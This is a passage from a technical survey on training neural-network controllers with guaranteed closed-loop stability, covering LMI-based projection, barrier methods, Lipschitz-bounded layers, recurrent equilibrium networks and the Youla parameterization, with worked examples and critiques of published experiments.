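as unknowns of their own. The stability condition is then equivalent to

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & 0 & (AQ + BL_1)^\top & L_3^\top \\ 0 & R & (BL_2)^\top & 0 \\ AQ + BL_1 & BL_2 & Q & 0 \\ L_3 & 0 & 0 & R \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

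which is linear in all the unknowns. The solver finds $Q$, $R$ and the $L_i$ together, and the weights follow from $\tilde K = L_1Q^{-1}$, $\tilde W = L_2R^{-1}$ and $W^1 = L_3Q^{-1}$.

The loop transformation matters most for local sectors. If a sector's lower limit $\alpha$ is positive, the original sector term contains $-2\alpha\beta\,v^\top\Lambda v$, whose negative sign prevents this rewriting. Earlier training methods set $\alpha$ to zero to avoid the term. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) considered that too coarse for feedback loops and used the transformation instead in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*.

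The new variables do not encode the layout of the network. If the policy has no linear path, so that $K = 0$, then $\tilde K$ must equal $\tilde WW^1$. In the new variables, this constraint becomes $L_1 = L_2R^{-1}L_3$, which is not convex, and each additional layer adds similar equations. The training objective also remains nonconvex because the reward depends on the weights themselves.

A policy that reads only some of the states needs a different substitution, because the measurement matrix then sits between the weights and $Q$. For controllers with memory, researchers use a substitution that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali introduced for linear controllers in 1997. Its simplest form requires the controller to have as many internal states as the plant. Junnarkar and colleagues used this substitution in their method for training with guaranteed margins, where each projection can change every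 unknown except the multiplier for the plant's uncertain block.

### Learning inside a box of safe weights

The first training methods with IQCs long predate deep reinforcement learning. Kretchmar (2000), at Colorado State University, treated both the nonlinear neurons and the changing weights as uncertain parts of the loop. Anderson, Young and colleagues describe the group's setup in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*. The learning agent runs in parallel with an engineered controller, and one IQC bounds the $\tanh$ neurons while another bounds the variation of the weights.

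Training alternates between learning and proving stability. The designer computes a box around the current weights such that the loop is stable as long as the weights stay inside it, even if they keep changing. The agent learns inside this box, and when the weights reach the edge, the designer computes a new box around them.

*Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes stability with fixed weights (static) from stability while the weights change (dynamic). The two matrices above each give a stable loop, but if the policy alternates between them at every step, the state can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. Certifying each policy separately doesn't rule out this growth. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and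 colleagues, 2007) later applied the approach to networks with memory.

Most newer schemes find a new Lyapunov matrix $P$ after each update, so they prove stability only for each policy separately. That is enough if training runs in simulation and the weights change only between trials. If a physical plant keeps running while the agent learns, the stability proof needs a common Lyapunov function, a limit on how often the weights change, or a certificate like Jin and Lavaei's, which covers all policies within fixed gradient bounds.

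### Penalties and barriers

Another approach adds the stability condition to the training objective. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) describes how Pauli, Funcke and co-workers used a barrier function in 2022 to turn training under an SDP constraint into unconstrained training. A typical barrier is the logarithm of the determinant of the LMI's matrix, which falls to minus infinity at the edge of the allowed set. Training must start inside the set and take steps short enough not to jump across the edge.

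The scalar loop with $u = -c\tanh(x)$, which the sector test certifies up to $c = 1.5$, shows how a barrier differs from a penalty. Suppose the reward is simply $c$. With a barrier of weight $\mu$, training maximizes $c + \mu\log(1.5 - c)$ and ends at $c = 1.5 - \mu$, inside the limit. With a penalty, it maximizes $c - \lambda_s\max(0,\, c - 1.5)$. If $\lambda_s$ is above 1, the best value is $c = 1.5$, and if it is below 1, training increases $c$ without bound. In a real problem, nobody knows in advance how steeply the reward rises at the limit, so the weight has to be found by trial and error.

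Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler tested a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix, which must not be positive. They trained $P$ and the multipliers along with the weights, so no training step required an SDP. On a pendulum, this worked about as well as their projection method. On a cart with a flexible rod, policies trained with the smallest penalty that led to certification in all three runs earned about a quarter of the reward achieved with projection, and had hardly changed from the initial linear controller. Smaller penalties gave more reward, but the final policies failed the test.

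Calafiore and El Ghaoui test stability only after training. They train in simulation, constraining the weights only to ensure that the network's equation has a unique solution, and then solve the LMI with the weights fixed. If the LMI has no solution, they suggest retraining with a penalty, changing the architecture or starting again from a certified linear controller. The guarantee doesn't depend on how training found the weights, but repeating this cycle may never produce a policy that passes. Adversarial training with a branch-and-bound verifier, described in the section on conservatism, also trains first and verifies afterward.

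### Imitation with a large certified region

A policy that closely imitates an existing controller may still destabilize the plant, because small errors change which states the plant reaches next. Yin and colleagues therefore minimize the imitation error while maximizing the volume of the certified ellipsoid. Weighting volume more heavily enlarges the guaranteed region but makes the imitation less accurate. If the original controller is poor, the copy may be more stable than the original.

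The algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts that are easier to solve. One step adjusts the network by gradient descent, another solves an SDP in the new variables, and a third increases the penalty on any mismatch between the two. Yin and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum, the pitch motion of an aircraft and the steering of a car. They also required the ellipsoid to lie within given limits on the state, so that no certified trajectory violates them.

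The method fixes all biases at zero to keep the equilibrium at the origin. Yin and colleagues concede that this arguably underuses the network. The local sectors depend on the weights, because larger weights widen the input intervals of deeper neurons. Sectors computed early in training may be wrong for the final network, so stability should be proved by a last test with the final weights.

### Projection after a gradient step

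Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, train networks with memory for plants whose state they can only partly measure. After a reinforcement learning step, they move the weights to the nearest point in a convex set of certified policies. They obtain this set by replacing $P = Q^{-1}$ in the stability condition with $2\bar P - \bar PQ\bar P$, where $\bar P$ is a guess from an earlier solution. They treat $\Lambda$ in the same way. With scalars, the reason is visible at once:

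$$\frac1q - \big(2\bar p - \bar p^2q\big) = \frac{(1 - \bar pq)^2}{q} \ge 0.$$

The replacement is never larger than the original, so any solution of the new condition also satisfies the old one. The two are equal at $q = 1/\bar p$. So if $\bar P$ and $\bar\Lambda$ come from the current policy's certificate, the new set contains the current policy and changes with it.

The method also covers nonlinear and uncertain plants. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler add guarantees on the response to disturbances and allow a larger class of controllers, which combine internal states with neurons that may feed one another. Each round of training works as follows:

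1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
2. With $\theta'$ fixed, a solver looks for $P$ and $\Lambda$. If it finds them, the algorithm keeps $\theta'$.
3. If not, the algorithm converts $\theta'$ to the new variables with the last $P$ and $\Lambda$ and finds the nearest point that satisfies the LMI.
4. It takes $P$ and $\Lambda$ from that point and finds the weights closest to $\theta'$ that they certify.

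Step 3 accepts a point slightly farther away than the nearest one, for instance 10 percent farther, because the nearest point can make the conversion back to weights numerically unreliable. Step 4 is included because points that are close in the new variables can be far apart in the weights. Training directly in the new variables gave results that varied more from run to run, with sudden drops in reward.

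The check in step 2 takes far less computation than the projections. For large networks, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons for the check and with the sixth power for each projection. Going from 16 neurons to 64 would multiply the work by 256 for the check and by about 4,000 for each projection.

### Rewards with and without the constraint

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler compared certified networks of 16 $\tanh$ neurons to linear controllers with the same guarantee and to networks trained without a constraint.

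The pendulum has the usual mass and length, and the controller measures only its angle. The cost includes only control effort. The certified network's cost was about a tenth of the linear controller's. The unconstrained networks reached almost zero cost by commanding no torque and letting the pendulum fall, so comparing the certified network with them doesn't show how much the stability constraint reduces performance.

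Even the factor of ten is hard to interpret. A trial ended early if the pendulum turned past 180 degrees or moved faster than 8 rad/s, and the remaining steps added nothing to the total. A low average can therefore come from efficient control or from early failure. In simulation from a tilt of 1 rad, the best certified network brought the pendulum upright with less effort than the best linear controller, though more slowly. But training started from tilts of up to 108 degrees, and the paper gives no certified region that would show how many of these starts are safe.

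For the cart with the flexible rod, the certificate guarantees that the gain from a disturbance force to the cart's position and velocity is at most about 1. The LMI uses a rigid model plus an uncertain block large enough that the resulting set of models includes the flexible rod's frequency response. Because its bounds are global, the certificate covers all starting states of this model, provided the motor has no force limit. The certified network earned clearly more reward than the linear controller and came close to the unconstrained network with the same architecture.

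Here too, the unconstrained networks did not stabilize the plant. The reward at each of the 2,000 steps was $e^{-|x|^2} + e^{-u^2}$, so a policy that never applies any force scores at least 2,000 out of a possible 4,000. This casts doubt on the rewards in the disk-margin experiment with the same cart. If that experiment used the same reward function, as the shared maximum of 4,000 suggests, a policy that applied no force would have outscored the linear controller, which scored about 1,500. The certified network scored 750 points less than the networks without a guarantee, and that gap may then result from moving the cart at all rather than from having to prove stability.

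The linear controllers in both experiments came from the same training algorithm as the networks, restricted to linear policies. A linear controller designed by a standard method, or one with a deliberate limit on its output, might have scored higher.

Gu and colleagues report that their projected training, which enforces a stability constraint, reached a higher final reward than ordinary policy gradient and used fewer samples. Their tasks included steering a car and regulating the frequency of a power system. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the advantage must come from the search for a policy. One plausible reason is that trajectories never diverge during training, so fewer samples are wasted.

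None of these studies measures how much requiring a certificate reduces performance. That would take a reward that penalizes instability and a comparison of the certified policy with the best policy that is stable in simulation.

### What the separation from linear control proves

Calafiore and El Ghaoui give a mathematical answer to whether a neural policy can beat linear control. Their plant is the unstable one from the section on sector bounds,

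$$x(k+1) = 1.5\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad |u(k)| \le 1,$$

with a starting state drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$. The cost is the expected sum of $\beta^kx(k)^2$ for a discount factor $\beta$ of at most 1. The neural policy is again the command $-1.5x$, clipped to the allowed range.

The competitors are all linear controllers, with or without memory, that never ask for more than the limit from any allowed starting state. Memory can't help with the first input, which has the form $u(0) = d + \kappa x(0)$. To respect the limit everywhere in $[-1,1]$, it needs $|d| + |\kappa| \le 1$. The best choice is $d = 0$ and $\kappa = -1$, which leaves half of the starting state uncorrected, so the expected value of $x(1)^2$ is at least $1/12$. The neural policy uses the larger gain near the origin and reduces this value to $1/36$, and from the second step on the state is zero. The costs are therefore

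$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\beta}{36} \ \text{ for the neural policy}, \qquad \text{at least } \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\beta}{12} \ \text{ for every such linear controller}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the neural policy's cost is at least 13 percent lower. If the cost also includes control effort, with weight $r$ on $u^2$, the proof works at $\beta = 1$ only for $r$ below $8/41$, or about 0.2.

The result is correct, but the comparison omits an obvious alternative, a linear controller with a saturating actuator. Sending the command $-1.5x$ to an actuator that saturates at $\pm1$ gives exactly the neural policy, with no network or training. The theorem therefore proves the benefit of clipping rather than of learning. Calafiore and El Ghaoui acknowledge that no such result can hold against arbitrary nonlinear feedback, since their policies are themselves nonlinear feedback.

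The same applies to their two-state example. A clipped linear-quadratic regulator has an average cost of about 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best linear controller they found that never reaches the limit. They estimated the 1.36 by sampling and present the comparison as an illustration, without a certificate.

The LMI does certify a performance bound for a different policy, which has two leaky ReLU neurons that feed each other and controls the plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$ with no input limit. The certified bound on the cost is $1.3006\,x(0)^2$, and the exact cost is $1.0744\,x(0)^2$. This policy acts as a linear gain of about $-1.22$, and a linear-quadratic regulator does slightly better, with a cost of $1.0687\,x(0)^2$. The example shows, as intended, that the certificate works for neurons in a loop. It does not show whether a trained and certified network can beat a well-designed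 linear controller with a clipped output.

### Whether projection keeps learning local

A common objection to projection is that it lets a policy explore only near a certified controller that the designer already had. Gu and colleagues raise this objection to the method of Anderson and colleagues, which uses boxes to restrict each update to a small range around the last weights. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* argues more broadly that such constraints could slow learning and limit what the network can express.

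A policy trained in small steps can still end up far from where it started. For example, $M_1$ can be changed into $M_2$ by shrinking its off-diagonal entry to zero and then growing the other off-diagonal entry, and every loop along the way is stable. A sequence of overlapping convex sets can cover this path, although no single set contains both $M_1$ and $M_2$.

Sometimes there is no such path. Consider the plant

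$$y(k) = -2.43\,y(k-2) + 2.7\,u(k-1) + 0.729\,u(k-3)$$

with the linear policy $u = -\kappa y$. The loop is stable at $\kappa = 1$ and at $\kappa = -1$, where all its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.9, but it is unstable at $\kappa = 0$. An algorithm that starts near one of the stable gains and takes short steps through stable policies never reaches the other. A richer policy, for example one with memory, may offer a way around.

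Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler prove that the convex set in the new variables in their method corresponds to all controllers with as many states as the plant for which the test has a solution with a positive definite $P$ and $\Lambda$. The set depends on the plant's fixed multiplier but not on the starting policy. The conservatism of the test limits the search, and changing the starting policy cannot remove that limit.

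The experiments support this only in part. Both started from a linear controller that already met the constraint, so they don't show how well the method works from a random start. The results for different network sizes suggest that the search is a bigger obstacle than the limits of the certified set. On the pendulum, the average cost, as a fraction of the maximum, was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one by setting the extra weights to zero, and the certificate carries over. The best certified policy with 32 neurons is therefore at least as good as the best with 8, but training didn't find it.

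The cost also rose when the policy stayed outside the certified set for longer. Projecting every fifth step instead of every step raised it from 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the variation between runs, and projecting every twentieth step raised it to 0.23. The next section covers methods that avoid the projection by choosing the weights from a family in which every member is stable.

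## Policies that are stable by construction

Projection repairs a policy after a training step has broken the stability condition, and each repair requires solving an SDP. A *direct parameterization* avoids these repairs with a smooth formula that turns any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the condition. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers instead of the weights, so every policy during training has a certificate.

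Take the scalar loop $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$ with $u = -c\tanh(x)$, which the sector test certifies for $-0.5 < c < 1.5$. Set

$$c = 0.5 + \tanh\theta$$

and train $\theta$ instead of $c$. Every real $\theta$ gives a certified policy, so training needs neither a solver nor a penalty weight. If the reward keeps rising up to the limit, $\theta$ grows without bound and $c$ approaches 1.5 ever more slowly.

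### A matrix with a bounded norm

For a weight matrix $W$, the simplest useful condition is $\|W\| \le 1$. Dividing a free matrix by its norm satisfies the condition, but the result always has norm exactly 1. The *Cayley transform* avoids this restriction. It takes a free square matrix $X$ and a free matrix $Y$ and computes

$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad A^\top = (I + Z)^{-1}(I - Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I + Z)^{-1}.$$

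The inverse always exists because $x^\top(I + Z)x = |x|^2 + |Yx|^2$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. Multiplying out gives $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ for any $X$ and $Y$.

With single numbers, $X$ cancels and only $Y = y$ remains:

$$A = \frac{1 - y^2}{1 + y^2}, \qquad B = \frac{-2y}{1 + y^2}.$$

The point $(A, B)$ lies on the unit circle. For $y = 0.5$, it is $(0.6, -0.8)$. Let $W = 2AB$, which is $-0.96$ for this point. Since $2|AB| \le A^2 + B^2 = 1$, $|W|$ never exceeds 1, and as $y$ varies, $W$ takes every value from $-1$ to 1. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, prove the same for matrices, where $W = 2A^\top B$ produces exactly the matrices with norm at most 1. Multiplying $W$ by $\gamma$ changes the bound to $\gamma$.

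### Lipschitz-bounded layers

A network made of such matrices has a bounded Lipschitz constant, but only through the loose product of norms. Wang and Manchester obtain the tighter LipSDP bound by placing the activation function between the two factors:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}} + b\big).$$

This is called a sandwich layer. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ has diagonal entries $e^{d_i}$, where the $d_i$ are free parameters. For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, every choice of $X$, $Y$, $d$ and $b$ gives a layer with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Stacking these layers and scaling the input and output each by $\sqrt\gamma$ gives a network with Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma$.

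The construction starts from the LipSDP matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues. Wang and Manchester ensure this by writing it as a product $PP^\top$. The matrix must also keep its pattern of zeros, and its diagonal blocks must themselves be diagonal because they contain the multipliers. The identity $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ makes these blocks diagonal, since $\Psi(AA^\top + BB^\top)\Psi = \Psi^2$. The multipliers are the diagonal entries of $\Psi^2$ divided by two, so training adjusts the network and its certificate together.

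Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every feedforward network satisfying the LipSDP condition belongs to the family. The family with bound 1 therefore includes the earlier two-neuron network, whose product of norms is 2 but whose LipSDP bound is 1. Projection and barrier methods for enforcing the same condition become a serious bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons, while a sandwich layer only requires inverting one matrix whose size is the layer's width.

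If a stable plant has gain $g$, a policy built this way with $\gamma < 1/g$ passes the small-gain test throughout training. Because the test is conservative, this bound also excludes some policies that would keep the closed loop stable.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Many controllers need memory because the sensors do not show the whole state. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, give a direct parameterization for networks with memory, which they call RENs. With internal state $s$, input $\tilde y$ and output $\tilde u$, a REN computes

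$$s(k+1) = F\,s(k) + B_2\,\tilde y(k) + B_1\,w(k) + b_s,$$

$$\tilde u(k) = C_2\,s(k) + D_{22}\,\tilde y(k) + D_{21}\,w(k) + b_u,$$

where the neurons' outputs are $w(k) = \phi(v(k))$ and their inputs are

$$v(k) = C_1\,s(k) + D_{12}\,\tilde y(k) + D_{11}\,w(k) + b_v.$$

Ordinary feedforward networks and all stable linear systems are special cases.

Every REN in the family is *contracting*. If two copies receive the same input but start in different states $s^a(0)$ and $s^b(0)$, then

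$$|s^a(k) - s^b(k)| \le K\alpha^k\,|s^a(0) - s^b(0)| \quad\text{with } \alpha < 1,$$

so the network gradually forgets its initial state. A designer can also prescribe an *incremental* IQC, which compares two runs with different inputs:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\big(\Delta\tilde u^\top M_{11}\,\Delta\tilde u + 2\,\Delta\tilde u^\top M_{12}\,\Delta\tilde y + \Delta\tilde y^\top M_{22}\,\Delta\tilde y\big) \ge -\kappa \quad\text{for every } T.$$

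The number $\kappa$ depends on the two initial states and is zero when they are equal. Choosing $M_{11} = -I$, $M_{12} = 0$ and $M_{22} = \gamma^2I$ bounds the Lipschitz constant from input signals to output signals by $\gamma$.

The contraction proof applies the sector test's matrix inequality to differences between trajectories. As in the previous section, the unknown weights appear in products with $P$ and $\Lambda$. Revay and colleagues treat these products as the unknowns and add an invertible matrix $E$ and a positive definite matrix $\bar P$. The network is contracting if

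$$H = \begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - \bar P & -(\Lambda C_1)^\top & (EF)^\top \\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - (\Lambda D_{11})^\top & (EB_1)^\top \\ EF & EB_1 & \bar P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

Its Lyapunov matrix is then $P = E^\top\bar P^{-1}E$. Manchester and colleagues note that the middle block also makes the network well-posed.

The weights follow from free parameters in four steps:

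1. Choose any square matrix $X$ and compute $H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ with a small $\varepsilon > 0$. This $H$ is always positive definite.
2. Read $EF$, $EB_1$ and $\bar P$ from the bottom row of $H$, and $\Lambda C_1$ from its first column.
3. Set $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + \bar P + Y - Y^\top)$ with any square matrix $Y$, which reproduces the upper left block.
4. Take $2\Lambda$ from the diagonal of the middle block and $-\Lambda D_{11}$ from the entries below it. Then remove the factors $E$ and $\Lambda$ to obtain the weights.

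The remaining weights don't affect contraction and can take any value. Step 4 describes the version in which no neuron feeds back into itself. In the general version, $\Lambda$ and $D_{11}$ come from additional free parameters.

A network with one state and one neuron is small enough to work out by hand. The matrix

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad X^\top X = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

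This is already positive definite, so set $\varepsilon = 0$. Then $\bar P = 1$, $E = 1.5$ and $\Lambda = 1$, and the weights are $F = \tfrac23$, $B_1 = -\tfrac23$ and $C_1 = 1$. Without input or biases, the network is

$$s(k+1) = \tfrac23\,s(k) - \tfrac23\,\phi(s(k)).$$

The right-hand side has slopes between 0 and $\tfrac23$, so any two trajectories do approach each other.

Revay and colleagues impose a Lipschitz bound by adding to $X^\top X$ another positive semidefinite matrix, which they compute from the input and output weights. They tested the effect on models that predict vibrations of an F-16 aircraft. The table compares the guaranteed bound with the largest sensitivity that a gradient-based search found.

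| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | 10 | 40 | 100 | none prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sensitivity found | 8.8 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Prediction error | 30.0% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

The tightest bound is nearly exact but almost doubles the prediction error. Adversarial perturbations of the input changed the output of two conventional recurrent networks by 980 and 290 times the size of the perturbation, compared with 37 and 8.6 times for two RENs. These networks model an aircraft but do not control it, so the experiment shows how well the bound works but not how much it would reduce performance in a feedback loop.

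### A faster variant

A REN is slow on a graphics processor because each neuron may depend on the one before it. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets $D_{11}$ to zero and replaces the separate activation functions with a feedforward network of Lipschitz constant at most 1, such as a stack of sandwich layers. A formula like the one for RENs keeps the gain of the linear part below 1, so the combination is contracting by the small-gain theorem.

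This approach need not be as restrictive as the most conservative test in the field, which it resembles, because training can choose both parts. For example, training can arrive at the kind of split that let the small-gain test certify the whole stable range of the scalar loop. Barbara and colleagues similarly note that the learned components can absorb the rescaling of signals between the two parts that analysts use to reduce conservatism.

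They measured the time per evaluation on an RTX 5090 graphics card, with similar numbers of parameters for both kinds of network.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting aircraft vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| Estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion process | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| Classifying digits read pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
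| Classifying small photographs | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

R2DN was about as accurate as the REN overall, slightly worse on the vibrations and photographs and better on state estimation. For a controller with a 20-millisecond time step, 767 microseconds would already be fast enough, so the main benefit is faster training. The ratio may be smaller on an ordinary processor, which handles the REN's sequential calculation better. The experiments used only contracting networks. For networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound, the current formula requires $D_{22} = 0$, which may make them less expressive when the bound is tight.

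Other groups reduce the computation differently. *L2RU* (2025) parameterizes a chain of linear systems and static nonlinearities with a prescribed gain bound, and its formula for the linear systems covers all those that meet the bound. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) reduces the number of internal states in an existing REN.

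### The Youla construction

A stable network can still destabilize the plant it controls. The *Youla parameterization*, which control theorists developed for linear systems in the 1970s, solves this problem by changing what the network receives as input. Suppose the plant is

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + d(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k) + n(k),$$

with disturbance $d$ and sensor noise $n$. The construction takes four steps:

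1. Choose a feedback gain $K$ that makes $A - BK$ stable and an observer gain $L$ that makes $A - LC$ stable.
2. Run the observer, a copy of the plant model with a correction term: $\hat x(k+1) = A\hat x(k) + Bu(k) + L\tilde y(k)$.
3. Compute the prediction error $\tilde y(k) = y(k) - C\hat x(k)$.
4. Apply $u(k) = -K\hat x(k) + \mathcal Q(\tilde y)(k)$, where $\mathcal Q$ is any contracting network with a finite Lipschitz bound.

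The plant and the observer receive the same input $u$, so it cancels from the estimation error $\tilde x = x - \hat x$:

$$\tilde x(k+1) = (A - LC)\,\tilde x(k) + d(k) - Ln(k).$$

The network's output therefore does not affect its input. Disturbances determine the prediction error, which passes through $\mathcal Q$, and the result enters the loop that $K$ and $L$ already stabilize. Since no feedback path runs through the network, its gain can be arbitrarily large.

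Consider the unstable plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k) + d(k)$ with an exactly measured state and the base controller $u = -0.7x$. The prediction error is simply the previous disturbance,

$$\tilde y(k) = x(k) - 1.2\,x(k-1) - u(k-1) = d(k-1).$$

With $\mathcal Q(\tilde y) = -g\tilde y$, the closed loop is $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) - g\,d(k-1) + d(k)$, which is stable for every $g$. If the correction were $-gx$ instead, the loop would be stable only for $-0.5 < g < 1.5$. At $g = 0.5$, the Youla policy removes the effect of a disturbance one step after it appears.

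### Errors in the model

The cancellation requires an exact model. If the plant's true factor is $1.2 + \delta$, the prediction error becomes $\delta x(k-1) + d(k-1)$. The state depends on the network's output, so the network is in a feedback loop again. At $\delta = 0.1$ and $g = 100$, the loop is highly unstable.

Bounding the network's gain restores the guarantee. For $|\delta| \le 0.1$, the base loop has a gain of at most $1/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5$ from the network's output to the state, and therefore at most 0.25 to the prediction error. By the small-gain theorem, every $\mathcal Q$ with gain below 4 keeps the loop stable. This limit is exact because, at $\delta = 0.1$, the network $\mathcal Q(\tilde y) = 4\tilde y$ puts the loop on the edge of instability.

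With an accurate model, the path from the network's output back to its input has a small gain, so the network can have a large gain. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses filters to make the allowed gain depend on frequency, so the network can react strongly at frequencies where model errors have little effect.

### Which controllers the construction can reach

For linear plants, every controller that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz has the Youla form with a contracting, Lipschitz $\mathcal Q$, so the construction excludes none of these controllers. Barbara and colleagues work out how far this extends to nonlinear plants, given a suitable base controller and observer.

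| Plant | Measurement | Closed loops with the Youla form |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of the state | All contracting, Lipschitz loops and no others |
| Nonlinear | Whole state, without noise | All contracting, Lipschitz loops and no others |
| Nonlinear, finite gain required | Part of the state | All finite-gain loops and no others |
| Nonlinear, contraction required | Part of the state | All contracting, Lipschitz loops, but also some others |

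The last row requires a base controller that acts on the observer's estimate. A REN of fixed size can represent only some of the possible $\mathcal Q$, but large enough RENs can approximate any contracting, Lipschitz system.

For linear plants, this also resolves a difficulty from the previous section, where $u = -y$ and $u = y$ both stabilize a plant but no path through stabilizing gains connects them. Both policies have a Youla form, so one can shrink the first policy's $\mathcal Q$ to zero and then grow the second's from zero. Every controller on this path stabilizes the plant, although most of them have memory.

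Barbara and colleagues explain the last row with the plant $x(k+1) = 0.5\,|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k)$. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, and the network computes $\min(2.5 - 5\tilde y,\, 0)$. Because of the absolute value, the estimation error evolves differently for positive and negative states. The network's output can change the sign of the state, so it affects the network's next input. Under a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from different starting states never converge to each other, but they remain bounded because the plant and observer share the same stable dynamics and the difference between them depends only on the disturbance. In general, two trajectories under the same inputs are guaranteed to end up within a distance proportional to the size of the unknown disturbance.

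*Neural system-level synthesis* is closely related. It searches over the maps from disturbances to states and inputs, and also reconstructs the disturbance from a plant model. In the comparison by Barbara and colleagues, it applies when the controller measures the whole state, and it guarantees finite gain rather than contraction.

### Experiments with Youla policies

Revay and colleagues tested the construction on a linear plant with step disturbances and a control input limited to $\pm5$. They fixed a random REN with 50 states and 500 neurons and optimized only its output weights, which is a convex problem. The nonlinear policy reacted strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones. A linear $\mathcal Q$ has to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so keeping the input within its limit for large disturbances also weakened the response to small ones and left a lasting error.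 They did not compare the policy with a strong linear controller with a clipped output, which might have done as well.

Barbara and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning on three simulated plants. The first has three states and a cost that counts only control effort, so the policy that minimizes it applies no control and lets the plant go unstable. The unconstrained networks did this in the pendulum experiment of the previous section. The Youla policy kept the plant stable in all ten training runs, with a clearly lower cost than the base controller.

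The second plant is a standard example in which the optimal linear controller has very small stability margins. For comparison, Barbara and colleagues also trained a REN that reads the measurement $y$ instead of the prediction error. It never came close to the optimal cost, and some of its policies looked stable over the 100-second training period but diverged in longer simulations. The Youla policy came close to the optimal cost and stayed stable. But its stability is guaranteed only for the exact model, and with a policy this close to the optimum, a tiny model error may be enough to destabilize the loop.

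The third experiment tests robustness on a cart balancing a pole whose mass is between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, while the base controller's design assumes 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues limited the network's gain with a frequency-dependent small-gain condition. Conventional recurrent networks (LSTMs) added to the same base controller became unstable for light poles when the test ran longer than the training. The Youla policy remained stable for all tested masses, and its performance was close to that of an optimal time-invariant linear controller designed for the true mass.

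In the same experiment, the small-gain condition allowed the Youla network about 227 times as much gain at every frequency as a network that had the same shape of filter but read the measurement directly. The direct network performed far worse. Making $\mathcal Q$ linear or removing the filter also worsened performance.

Networks trained without a base controller did not reliably learn to balance the pole. The successful LSTMs reached a cost similar to the Youla policy's, but they needed many more training rounds and became unstable in longer tests. Unlike these networks, which had to learn from data, the Youla policy was given a model and a stabilizing controller, so the comparison measures the value of that knowledge as well as of the architecture.

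### The need for a model and a base controller

A designer who already has a model, a stabilizing controller and a convergent observer has arguably solved much of the problem. For linear plants, standard methods supply all three, and a stable plant needs no base controller. In these cases, the network only has to improve performance, which is where learning is most useful.

For a nonlinear plant with few sensors, the observer may be the hardest part to design. Revay and colleagues suggest training a REN as the observer. The effect of its initial estimate always dies out, but its estimates converge to the true state only if the network reproduces the plant model exactly. If the one-step error is at most $\rho$, the final estimation error is at most a constant multiple of $\rho/(1-\alpha)$. When the observer is not exact, the Youla guarantee for an exact observer no longer applies, and the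 designer also needs a gain bound on $\mathcal Q$.

Another approach is to use the small-gain condition directly, without an observer. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) does this with a controller of prescribed gain, but notes that bounding the gain of a general nonlinear plant can be difficult.

Junnarkar and colleagues note that their projection method applies to a broader class of uncertain plants and does not require a base controller. The difference is smaller in practice because both of their experiments started from a linear controller that already met the constraint.

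### Behaviour that contraction rules out

A contracting loop with constant inputs has exactly one equilibrium, so it cannot settle at either of two resting positions, or pass an obstacle on the left or right, depending on where it started. It also cannot retain the effect of a single event forever. Some well-behaved loops are not contracting, such as the earlier loop in which trajectories from 2 and 2.1 first move apart and then both converge to zero.

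Known inputs offer a partial remedy. A planner can tell the policy which side to take, and a clock signal can drive a periodic motion. Different commands can then produce different motions, although all trajectories still converge to the same motion for each fixed sequence of commands. Revay and colleagues mention that their formula can allow "slowly expanding" networks, but these networks lose the stability guarantee.

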